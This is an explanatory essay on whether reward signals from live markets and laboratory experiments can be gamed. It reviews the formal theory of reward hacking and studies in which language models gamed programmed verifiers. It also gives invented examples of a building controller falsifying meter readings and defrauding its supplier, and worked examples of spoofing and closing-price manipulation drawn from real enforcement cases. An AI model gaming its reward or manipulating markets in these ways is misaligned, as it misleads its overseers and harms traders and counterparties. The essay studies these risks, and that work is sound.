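# Can Reward Signals from Live Markets and Physical Systems Be Gamed?

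## What is training on real-world consequences, and why is it said to resist gaming?

Training on real-world consequences, more formally called consequential-feedback training, lets an AI system act and then rewards it based on the effects of its actions on real markets, people or equipment. A system that sets prices might be scored on the day's revenue, and one that designs alloys might be scored on the load at which a test bar snaps. Supporters expect systems trained this way to learn things no human has written down. Some also think that such scores are hard to cheat.

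### How reinforcement learning works

The underlying method is reinforcement learning, which David Silver and Richard Sutton describe in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. Silver is known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton won the Turing Award (Amii, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, 2025).

Suppose a program runs a drinks kiosk. Each morning it reads the weather forecast and sets a price, and each evening it receives the day's profit. The rule it uses to choose a price from the forecast is its policy. At first, the policy picks prices more or less at random. When a high price on a hot day earns more than usual, the training algorithm makes high prices more likely on hot days. When a price does badly, the algorithm makes it less likely in similar weather. The program is never told the right price. It receives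 only a number, the reward signal, and training pushes the policy towards whatever makes that number large. The goal is usually to maximise the total reward over a long period, so an action that loses money today can still be worth taking. In a language model, the policy is the neural network, and its actions are the words and commands it produces.

The reward is only a measure of the intended goal, which is what the designers want. Let R be the reward and V be how well the outcome meets that goal. Training looks for a policy π that maximizes the expected reward, E[R | π]. The designers care about E[V | π], but V appears nowhere in the computation. As long as the two rise together, nobody notices the difference. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising R in a way that leaves V unchanged or lowers it. The kiosk's owner presumably wants a business that lasts, and watering down the lemonade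 would raise the evening's profit without serving that goal.

### Three sources of reward

Training requires a verifier, the engineers' term for whatever turns the system's output, or its results, into a number. Much of the recent history of language models consists of changes in verifiers.

In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, described how the company built the chatbot's first verifier from human ratings. People chose which of two completions of the same prompt they preferred. Engineers trained a reward function on many such choices, then trained the chatbot against that function. The chatbot was friendly and useful but bad at mathematics, because the reward did not measure whether an answer was correct. Fedus made the same point a year later in an interview covered by the Chinese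 technology outlet 机器之心 in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). He said that preference rewards encode style, intent and form.

Programmed checks fixed much of that. If the prompt is "what is 2 plus 2?", a program can compare the answer with 4. Software often comes with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check its output, and a proof in the formal language Lean either passes the checker or fails. These checks take very little compute, so training can rely on them heavily. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. 机器之心 credits this automatic checking for much of AI's speed in mathematics, where OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once in October 2026, some of them with Lean proofs. But a compiler can't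 determine whether a new alloy will crack at high temperature.

A grounded reward is read from the environment after the system has acted, not from someone's opinion of the action. To test how a proposed alloy responds to heat, for example, someone has to make the alloy and heat it, which costs far more than running a proof checker. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Marinka Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where verification is nearly free and often immediate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A learning system in biomedicine therefore has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

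Silver and Sutton count a person's judgement as grounded if it comes after the consequence being judged. For example, a baker can serve a cake and ask a guest whether it tasted good. The guest's answer is grounded because it reports an effect of the recipe. If the baker instead asks an expert whether the recipe looks promising, the answer is a human rating, made before anyone has tasted the cake.

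### Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton object to human ratings mostly because an expert scores a health plan, a lesson or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. They call this human prejudgement and say that it "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. If a strategy would work well but the rater fails to see why, the policy gets a low reward for it, and training makes the policy less likely to use it.

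They cite AlphaZero as evidence that a system can exceed this ceiling. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. They also imagine an agent that learned to reason from human texts of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from texts of 300 years ago, which might use Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by running experiments, which a system that never interacts with the world could not do.

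This seems right, with two qualifications. First, people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced, so the ceiling is what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do themselves. Second, AlphaZero worked in games, where the rules determine exactly who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of that generation never moved from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended problems without one.

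"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes using real-world measurements as rewards for tasks that don't come with one. Its candidates include profit, sales, income, stocks, costs, likes, visits, exam results, yields, error rates, energy consumption, pleasure and pain. A health assistant could be rewarded based on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor based on exam results, and a system meant to slow global warming based on measured carbon dioxide.

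Oddly, one of their examples relies on a simulator. For a system that looks for stronger materials, they suggest using measurements from a materials simulator, which is a sophisticated programmed check. Success in simulation can differ greatly from success in the real world. The company Discovered Materials runs a benchmark, Material Discovery Bench, in which language models search for new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips, and it checks the candidates with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. The best of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run by that standard, but only one discovery across all seven models had a plausible route to synthesis.

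The ceiling argument is that grounded rewards let a system learn more than its raters know. This is a claim about capability, and it would hold even if grounded rewards were as easy to game as any others. The claim that they are harder to game is separate, and a company that builds laboratories states it most clearly.

### Periodic Labs and the laboratory as reward

Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded Periodic Labs in 2025. Cubuk had led materials research at Google DeepMind, including work on GNoME, a system that predicted large numbers of new stable crystals. The founders raised $300 million in their first round and set out to find a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance in much less extreme cold than today's superconductors need. Their first laboratory does powder synthesis, which involves mixing powders of existing materials, heating them,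 and seeing what forms. The process is simple enough for a robot to carry out. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, an investor's research note, calls it a cheap and general method that accounts for a large fraction of solid-state materials.

Fedus describes the objective as replacing the "math graders and code graders" of current training with a "physical reward function". The model still uses simulations, but experimental results override them when the two disagree. He and Cubuk give three reasons for needing their own laboratory. Published data are noisy (one of their engineers found that reported values of a single property spanned many orders of magnitude). Scientists rarely publish failures, so a model that learns from papers learns almost entirely from successes. Discovery also takes repeated attempts, which a model cannot make by reading.

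When the interviewer asked how the company would measure its progress, Cubuk first named the temperature at which a material superconducts (the record at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin), then more practical properties such as ductility, toughness and strength. He said the laboratory can measure these directly and the model gets a very clear signal: "It's hard to hack, unlike these other LLM training techniques." The venture capital firm a16z, which led the investment, makes a stronger claim in *Investing in Periodic Labs*: when you predict a material's properties and then make it, "you know definitively whether you were right."

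Cubuk's version is more careful because it uses "hard", which is a matter of degree, instead of "definitively". It was also a forecast, since the company was still building its laboratory. Cubuk presented it as an obvious feature of physical measurement, without experimental evidence.

*1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 网易, describes a laboratory in Menlo Park, California, that runs day and night. It repeats a loop: predict which material to make and how to make it, make it, find out what was produced, and revise. While the experiments run, the model can keep learning from earlier results.

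In September 2026 Periodic Labs released its first model, Periodic Neon, which interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays into bright peaks at particular angles, and the positions of the peaks identify the material. Laboratory samples are usually mixtures, so the peaks of different materials overlap. On 134 hard cases that the company assembled, Neon succeeded on 55.3 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which managed about 40 percent. It also led on 198 easier problems whose chemical systems the company had kept out of the training data. Neon's results are partly due to the software tools around the model. At a similar cost per problem, Periodic's toolset had 3.8 times the success rate of a setup that used Claude Code with standard diffraction tools.

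This is good evidence that laboratory data can train a strong specialist model, but it has little bearing on Cubuk's remark. Neon reads an instrument's output, so it could be part of the measurement chain, which is the series of steps from a physical quantity through sensor and analysis software to the number used as reward. A test of "hard to hack" would put a policy under heavy pressure to raise a measured property and then examine how the policy raised it.

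Other groups are building similar systems. Radical AI, which has a US Air Force contract to develop alloys for hypersonic flight, also wants to use feedback from physical experiments as its training signal, according to Cognitive Revolution. For *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Katia Riddle visited an autonomous laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots have replaced the benches and a model has written entries in the lab notebook. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Patrick Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories working around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies.

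In biology, 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) announced a "physical AI verifier" based on wet-lab experiments. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, 211 went to a laboratory, and 17 met the preset standard for binding. The laboratory tested only about one in 1,500 designs, which suggests how scarce physical feedback is. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on Periodic's approach, Rishabh Agarwal (2026) lists high-throughput autonomous laboratories as a bottleneck for physical science, alongside intelligence.

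### The claim as an argument

Spelled out, the reasoning behind "hard to hack" goes roughly like this:

1. The reward comes from reading the world after the system has acted.
2. Nobody can deceive the world.
3. So the reward rises only if the system achieves the result.
4. So whatever raises the reward also serves the intended goal.

The argument's intuitive appeal comes from its second premise. A confident tone can win over a human rater, and a program that does not work can still pass a carelessly written unit test. But whether a powder heated in a furnace turns into a superconductor does not depend on anyone's opinion.

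Step (3) does not follow without the further assumption that only the desired result can change the reward. Premise (2) is about the world, whereas the reward is a number in a computer. For a strength test, the assumption means that only a stronger bar produces a higher reading, and for a business, that only good trading produces a larger bank balance. These are separate factual claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

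Step (4) also requires that the result the reward measures is what the designers wanted, and that the system caused no side effects, meaning damage that the reward leaves out. Suppose the language tutor is rewarded for exam results, nobody cheats, and the marks go up because the student gave better answers. Step (3) then holds, but the student may still be unable to hold a conversation in Spanish.

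Cubuk's remark supports the argument only up to step (3), and only for physical measurements. Silver and Sutton do not claim step (4) either. They compare rewards to the goals that people set for one another, which people revise when they see someone "gaming the system" or neglecting long-term well-being, and they say that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They rely on users' reactions to correct the reward as training goes on. A reply on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, disputes that this is enough in its title, *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Silver and Sutton also give one reason for doubt. They write that agents that act on their own over long periods give humans fewer opportunities to step in, and their plan for repairing a bad reward depends on humans stepping in.

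## Which kinds of gaming does contact with reality remove, and which does it leave?

Whether a reward is "hard to hack" depends on what counts as hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call R, the reward used in training, the proxy reward, and V the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

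E[R | π′] > E[R | π] and E[V | π′] < E[V | π].

So some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Gaming is slightly broader, because it also includes raising the proxy while the true reward stays the same.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, because it never scores one policy above another that the owner prefers.

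That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, earns a proxy reward of only 0.9 but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are allowed, almost any proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial and gives every policy the same score. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. Each non-trivial reward therefore has one direction in which it increases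 fastest. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and a set of policies that includes all small adjustments allows that change. The same argument applies if only policies that already score close to the maximum are considered. The exception is a finite set of policies, which, apart from a degenerate case, always allows some non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

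This proof does not involve measurement error, so the theorem holds even when the instrument is flawless. The reward then equals the quantity it is supposed to measure, and the theorem applies to the gap between that quantity and what the designers want. If a shop owner cares about profit and, even slightly, about treating customers honestly, then profit is a hackable proxy even when it is measured to the cent.

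Accurate measurement does help a lot, though, when the measured quantity is the goal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. They could compute the correct reasons exactly, so they could compare a perfect reward with several flawed ones. On rules the model had not seen in training, 150 steps with the perfect reward raised its true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite about eight features when only three mattered. Its flawed score reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667.

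*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues partly agree, noting that a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though that policy is no cause for concern. They also stress that a hackable reward may never get hacked in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not predict which exploits training will find. Contact with reality removes some of the exploits that training finds most often.

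### Errors in a simulator

A simulator predicts what happens next, and a policy trained in one can earn reward by exploiting its errors. Skalse and colleagues describe a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so effectively that it broke the simulator.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition of hacking to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another and the real environment reverses that order. Over any set of policies with room for small adjustments, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two rankings is trivial. Simulators are worse than proxy rewards in one respect, because restricting training to a finite list of policies guarantees that a safe imperfect proxy reward exists but doesn't guarantee that a safe imperfect simulator does.

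The paper also works out how accurate a simulator has to be. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and planning looks about H steps ahead. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state. If H < √(ε/δ), one policy cannot score more than ε points above another in the simulator and more than ε points below it in reality. For a horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of one point, δ has to stay below one in ten thousand. Few simulators of a factory or a market will come close to that accuracy.

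If δ is zero, the horizon has no limit. δ is zero for a policy that learns in the environment where it will work, because the training and deployment environments are the same. This is the best argument for grounded rewards, and it is nearly a tautology. But it assumes that the environment stays the same, and last summer's market is only an imperfect model of next summer's, particularly once other traders have adapted to the policy.

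The simulator problem also occurs in finance. Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, trained trading programs in a neural network's imitation of a synthetic options market. The synthetic market contained no arbitrage, meaning riskless profit from inconsistent prices, but the network's errors created some. Zhang calls this "ghost arbitrage" and proves, under certain assumptions, that standard reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards it. The experiments are less striking than the proof, because every learner that Zhang penalised for relying on impossible prices earned zero or less on average, while a baseline that never traded earned a little. In a real market, a policy can't profit from ghost arbitrage because nobody would take the other side of the trade.

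### Answers that a program accepts

Programmed checks have a different weakness. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of toy trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for the rule behind the labels, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car." The checker ran the submitted rule on the same trains and compared the results with the labels. Some models submitted a list of the labels instead of a rule (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on), and the checker accepted it.

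To catch these shortcuts, the researchers renamed the trains and ran the answer again, since only a real rule, not a list, would still work. GPT-5 nano passed the original check with a shortcut on 368 of 1,000 tasks, and the full GPT-5 did so on 4. Models trained without programmed rewards never did this, but neither did some models trained with them, such as Olmo-3 32B.

Helff and colleagues found firmer evidence of the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original check and one with the renaming check. With the original check, the two scores began to diverge about halfway through the 500 steps, and the final gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

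The models in this task copied the labels, which served as an answer key. An untested alloy has no answer key, so a model that can recite the measured strengths of a thousand known alloys still has to predict the strength of the next one. But Helff and colleagues prevented the copying with another program, not a physical experiment. Copying fails when a system is tested on a case whose answer it has not seen, and new experiments are a reliable, if expensive, source of such cases.

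### Trading rules fitted to the past

Traders have faced the same problem for decades. A backtest simulates how a trading rule would have performed on past prices. Backtest overfitting happens when somebody tries many rules on the same price history and keeps the one that did best, possibly by chance.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how few trading rules a researcher needs to try before one with no skill looks good. It uses the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns, scaled to a year. A rule with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but estimates from one year of data scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a researcher tries N independent rules with no skill and keeps the one with the highest estimate, the expected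 value of that estimate grows with N but stays below √(2 ln N). With ten rules, it is already 1.57, which most investors would find attractive.

A longer history helps slowly, since the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than about 45 independent rules should expect to find one that has a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 but no skill. Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the problem by generating 1,000 days of random prices and searching 8,800 trading rules, each of which specified a business day of the month to enter, a holding period, and a size of loss that would trigger an exit. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at under 1 percent, because the test did not account for the other 8,799 rules. Readers of a published backtest rarely learn how many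 rules were tried. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, from the same group, gives a numerical method for estimating the chance that a given backtest is overfit.

Live trading exposes such a rule because it tests the rule on prices that weren't used to choose it. If future returns don't depend on past ones, the rule's expected profit drops to zero. It can drop below zero when gains tend to reverse. Bailey and colleagues showed that in such series, the rules with the best past results have the worst future ones.

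This protection lasts only while nobody uses the live results to choose between rules, which is what consequential-feedback training does. If a company runs a thousand policies for a month and reinforces the most profitable, it is fitting them to that month's prices just as it would to historical data, and choosing the best of a thousand again favors policies that were lucky.

### Language models trading live

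Language models add another problem to backtests because they may have read about the test period. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, in a period before the model's training cutoff and a comparable one after it. All five did much worse in the later period.

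Careless timing can create false profits in a backtest too. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067 percent when each headline became visible only at the minute it was published. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version traded on before anyone could have read them.

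A live test excludes both errors because the outcomes have not happened when the model trades. Results so far are mostly poor. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, four of six models lost money in the first season, which ended in November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5. A later round gave eight models $10,000 each in four two-week contests on US technology stocks. According to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), they lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in 6 of 32 results. The same article cites a count of 11 such arenas, which found that every arena had at least one profitable model but the median model made money in only two.

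In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), all 21 models tested made money on US stocks over 50 trading days, though probably more because of the US stock market that autumn than because of the models. Over the same days, 17 of the 21 lost money on the betting market Polymarket. The prices were live but the trades were simulated, so no model could move a price by trading. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models traded on live currency data for six weeks, with results ranging from a gain of 9.9 percent to a loss of 15.1 percent.

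Six weeks is far too short for the last result to rank the models by skill. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Across 91 runs of six models, Wang found no statistically significant profit beyond what the portfolios' exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) also distinguishes an agent that made money from one that held what any similar portfolio would have held. Live trading removes false profits that come from remembering the past, but luck can still strongly affect the results. These contests also tested models that had not been trained on the contests' profits, so they show little about what a policy would do if it were trained to raise those profits.

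### The four routes that remain

Real consequences therefore remove exploits that depend on a mistaken substitute for the world, such as a faulty simulator, an answer key or a remembered price history. Four other ways of earning an undeserved reward do not need such a substitute:

- A false reading: the recorded number improves but the quantity it is supposed to measure does not. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot hand that moved between the camera and an object, so that it looked as if it had grasped the object.
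- Manipulation of others: the measured result is real, but the system got it by deceiving or pressuring people, or the programs that act for them. A market is made of buyers and sellers, and a trader who places orders only to cancel them (spoofing) can earn real money from their mistakes.
- An uncounted cost: the result is real and nobody was deceived, but the system caused side effects that no instrument measures or that arrive after the measurement has ended.
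- Luck or hidden risk: the reward is accurate for the period observed, but that period was unusually kind. The policy may have had no effect, or it may have accepted a small chance of a very large loss.

In an invented example, an office building normally spends $10,000 a month on energy. Its owner installs a learning controller and rewards it with the monthly saving, calculated from the building's meter and the supplier's charges and credits. The true value counts gains and losses to everyone affected over the life of the equipment, averaged over the weather and prices that might occur.

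An honest policy cools the building at night, when electricity is cheap, and stops heating empty rooms. It saves $1,200 and harms nobody.

As an example of a false reading, suppose the meter samples the power once a minute, and the controller learns to run the chillers in bursts between samples. The recorded cost falls to $7,500, but the real cost rises to $10,200 because stopping and starting wastes energy.

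The controller manipulates others by exploiting a scheme in which the supplier pays customers for using less than they had forecast. It submits inflated forecasts and collects $1,800 for cuts it never made. The meter is accurate and the payment is real, but it only moves money from the supplier to the owner. The supplier has also spent $300 on standby power that nobody needed.

A policy with uncounted costs lets the offices reach 29 degrees in the afternoon and switches off the small heaters that protect the oil in the compressors. The $2,000 it saves is real, but the staff do $2,500 less work and the compressors lose $1,000 worth of useful life, a loss the owner will notice next year.

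The policy with a hidden risk switches the building from a fixed electricity price to the hourly wholesale price. This saves $1,500 in 49 months out of 50, but in the other month a price spike costs $100,000. On average, the policy loses $530 a month (0.98 × 1,500 − 0.02 × 100,000 = −530).

| Policy | Measured monthly reward | True monthly value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest saving | $1,200 | $1,200 |
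| False reading | $2,500 | −$200 |
| Manipulation of the supplier | $1,800 | −$300 |
| Uncounted costs | $2,000 | −$1,500 |
| Hidden risk | $1,500 in 49 months of 50 | −$530 |

In an ordinary month the honest policy earns the lowest reward of the five, so training on ordinary months would favour the other four. A better meter would correct only the false reading. A longer evaluation would include the worn compressors and eventually the price spike, but not the afternoons lost to the heat. How bad the manipulation looks depends on whose interests count. An owner who cares only about the building's accounts would value it at the full $1,800, at least until the supplier reclaimed the money.

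Hidden risk also falls outside Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of hacking, which compares expected rewards. The expected reward of buying at wholesale prices is −$530, well below the honest policy's $1,200. Over enough months, the reward and the true value agree. Training goes wrong because it covers a limited number of months, and nearly four years in five would pass without a spike.

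## Can a trading system raise its profit by moving the market?

A trading system trained on its profit can influence its own reward, because its orders help set the market prices that determine the profit. The bank balance can therefore be accurate even if the system earned the money by pushing a price away from the level that ordinary supply and demand would have set. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) defines market manipulation as practices intended to distort a price temporarily, regardless of the asset's actual supply, demand or underlying value. Whether such a distortion is profitable depends on how prices respond to orders.

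### The order book and price impact

Most stock and futures exchanges run a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. Each offer, called a limit order, specifies a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how electronic exchanges process every order the instant it arrives, under a rule called price-time priority. The best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. Owners can cancel an order any time before it trades, usually at little or no cost.

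Here is a small invented book for one share:

| Shares wanted | Price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| | $100.03 | 500 |
| | $100.02 | 300 |
| | $100.01 | 200 |
| 300 | $99.99 | |
| 400 | $99.98 | |

A trader who wants 500 shares at once buys the 200 offered at $100.01 and then 300 at $100.02, paying $100.016 on average. The cheapest remaining offer is now $100.03. The trader's purchase has raised the price, an effect called price impact.

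Some of the impact, which economists call temporary impact, fades as new sellers arrive. The rest, called permanent impact, lasts because other traders treat the purchase as news. Aldridge describes a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which an informed trader hides among people who trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell, sees only the total flow of orders and uses it to set the price. Because the market maker can't tell who is informed, it raises the price after heavy buying by anyone.

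Buying tends to raise a market's price. This is useful when the buyers have relevant information, because the price then reflects it, but a trader without any can also raise the price by buying.

### When a round trip pays

A trading system usually can't profit by buying shares to push the price up and then selling them, because selling pushes the price back down. Suppose permanent price impact is linear and symmetric, so every share bought adds λ dollars to the price and every share sold subtracts λ dollars. With λ = $0.001, buying 1,000 shares raises the price from $100 to $101, at an average cost of $100.50 per share. Selling them lowers the price back to $100, at an average sale price of $100.50. The trades break even, so the system loses whatever it pays in fees.

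Splitting the trades up doesn't help. A trader who holds q shares faces a price of P + λq, whatever sequence of trades led there, so selling the shares back brings in exactly what buying them cost. News may move the price in the meantime, but it is as likely to hurt as to help. Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl proved in 2004 that if the impact of a trade depends only on its size, permanent impact has to be linear in this way, or some round trip will have a positive expected profit.

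Measured impact is often nonlinear. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) cites a large empirical literature in which the immediate impact of a single trade grows more slowly than its size. If permanent impact has the same shape, many small purchases raise the price by more than one large sale of the same total size lowers it.

For example, suppose an order for n hundred shares moves the price by 10 cents times the square root of n, and is filled at the midpoint of that move. Nine separate purchases of 100 shares raise the price from $100 to $100.90, at an average cost of $100.45 per share. Selling all 900 shares in one order lowers the price by only 30 cents, for an average sale price of $100.75. The trader makes $270 before costs. This assumes that nobody notices the pattern, which is unlikely if the trader repeats it all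 day.

A round trip can also be profitable if it attracts momentum traders, who buy whatever has recently gone up. Suppose impact is linear again, and the rise from $100 to $101 leads them to buy 1,500 shares, which takes the price to $102.50. The manipulator, who paid an average of $100.50, now sells 1,000 shares at an average of $102 and earns $1,500. When the momentum traders sell, the price falls from $101.50 to $100. They paid an average of $101.75 and get back $100.75, so they lose the same $1,500 that the manipulator gained.

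### Spoofing

In all these examples, the manipulator has to buy real shares at rising prices. A spoofer instead moves the price with orders it intends to cancel. This can work because when the orders waiting in the book are mostly on one side, traders take the imbalance as a sign that the number of investors wanting to buy or sell has changed, and the price moves accordingly (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020).

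Suppose buyers are offering $99.99 for a share and sellers are asking $100.01. A spoofer could proceed as follows:

1. It places a genuine order to buy 1,000 shares at $99.97, then offers 20,000 shares for sale just above $100.01.
2. Other traders see heavy supply and lower their prices. One of them sells the spoofer 1,000 shares at $99.97.
3. The spoofer cancels the large offer, and the price recovers.
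4. It places a genuine order to sell its 1,000 shares at $100.03, then bids for 20,000 shares just below $99.99.
5. Other traders see heavy demand and raise their prices. One of them pays $100.03, and the spoofer cancels the large bid.

The spoofer has made $60. Someone who bought at $100.01 and sold at $99.99 without spoofing would have lost $20. The large orders cost nothing unless they trade. If a big seller fills the bid for 20,000 shares and the price then drops by 10 cents, the spoofer loses $2,000, about as much as it makes in 33 successful rounds.

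Michael Coscia, who owned a small trading firm in New Jersey, ran this kind of cycle in futures markets between August and October 2011. His programs repeated the cycle tens of thousands of times, taking about two-thirds of a second each time, and earned him about $1.4 million. American and British regulators fined him in 2013. At his trial, the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". In November 2015 the jury convicted him of fraud and spoofing, the first criminal conviction under the anti-spoofing provision that the US Congress passed in 2010. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

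Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London. His software kept large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and shifted them whenever the market moved, so they pushed the price down but were rarely filled. It ran for much of 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash, though researchers disagree about how much. Aldridge's survey cites a study that found high-frequency traders had amplified the crash as buyers and sellers withdrew, but had not triggered it. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted gains of at least $12.8 million. In January 2020, a US judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement after he had cooperated with prosecutors.

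Traders at large banks have spoofed markets too. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, traders on JPMorgan's precious metals and Treasury desks placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders between 2008 and 2016. Byrd (2022) notes in *Learning Not to Spoof* that the bank agreed in September 2020 to pay $920 million, a record settlement for the CFTC. About $312 million of that was compensation for victims. Prosecutors agreed to defer two fraud charges against the bank for three years. In 2022, a jury convicted two of its senior metals traders, and both were sentenced to prison.

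### Profits from a position elsewhere

Moving a price can also pay without any fake orders, if the trader holds a larger position whose value depends on that price. Suppose a trader owns a contract that pays out on today's closing price as if it were N shares. Just before the close, the trader buys Q real shares and raises the price by λQ, so the contract gains λQN. In a bad case, the price falls back overnight before the trader can sell the shares. They cost P + λQ/2 on average and fetch P − λQ/2, a loss of λQ². Altogether the trader makes

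λQN − λQ² = λQ(N − Q).

The trader makes a profit whenever the contract covers more shares than the trader buys. Suppose each share bought raises the price by λ = $0.001, and the trader holds a contract on 10,000 shares and buys 1,000. The trader gains $10,000 on the contract and loses $1,000 on the shares, for a profit of $9,000. Buying 5,000 shares would raise the profit to its maximum of $25,000.

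Athena Capital Research, a New York firm, did something similar between a stock's ordinary trading and its closing auction, according to a 2014 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When Nasdaq announced that an auction had more buyers than sellers, Athena committed to selling in the auction, then bought the shares in the last seconds before it. Those purchases raised the price at which Athena would sell. The waiting buyers absorbed its shares, so the sale didn't push the price back down. Using the earlier numbers, Athena would pay $100.50 on average and sell at $101. In the final seconds of most trading days in the second half of 2009, Athena accounted for more than 70 percent of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks. It paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

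A much larger case began in July 2025, when the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. According to SEBI's interim order, on the morning of 17 January 2024 the firm bought bank shares and futures worth about 44 billion rupees. At the same time it built an options position, 7.3 times as large, that would gain if the index fell. Later that day it sold the shares and futures. It lost about 620 million rupees on them and made 7.35 billion rupees (about $88 million) on the options. In the formula's terms, N was about seven times Q. SEBI barred Jane Street from the market and impounded 48.4 billion rupees (roughly $565 million) as alleged unlawful gains.

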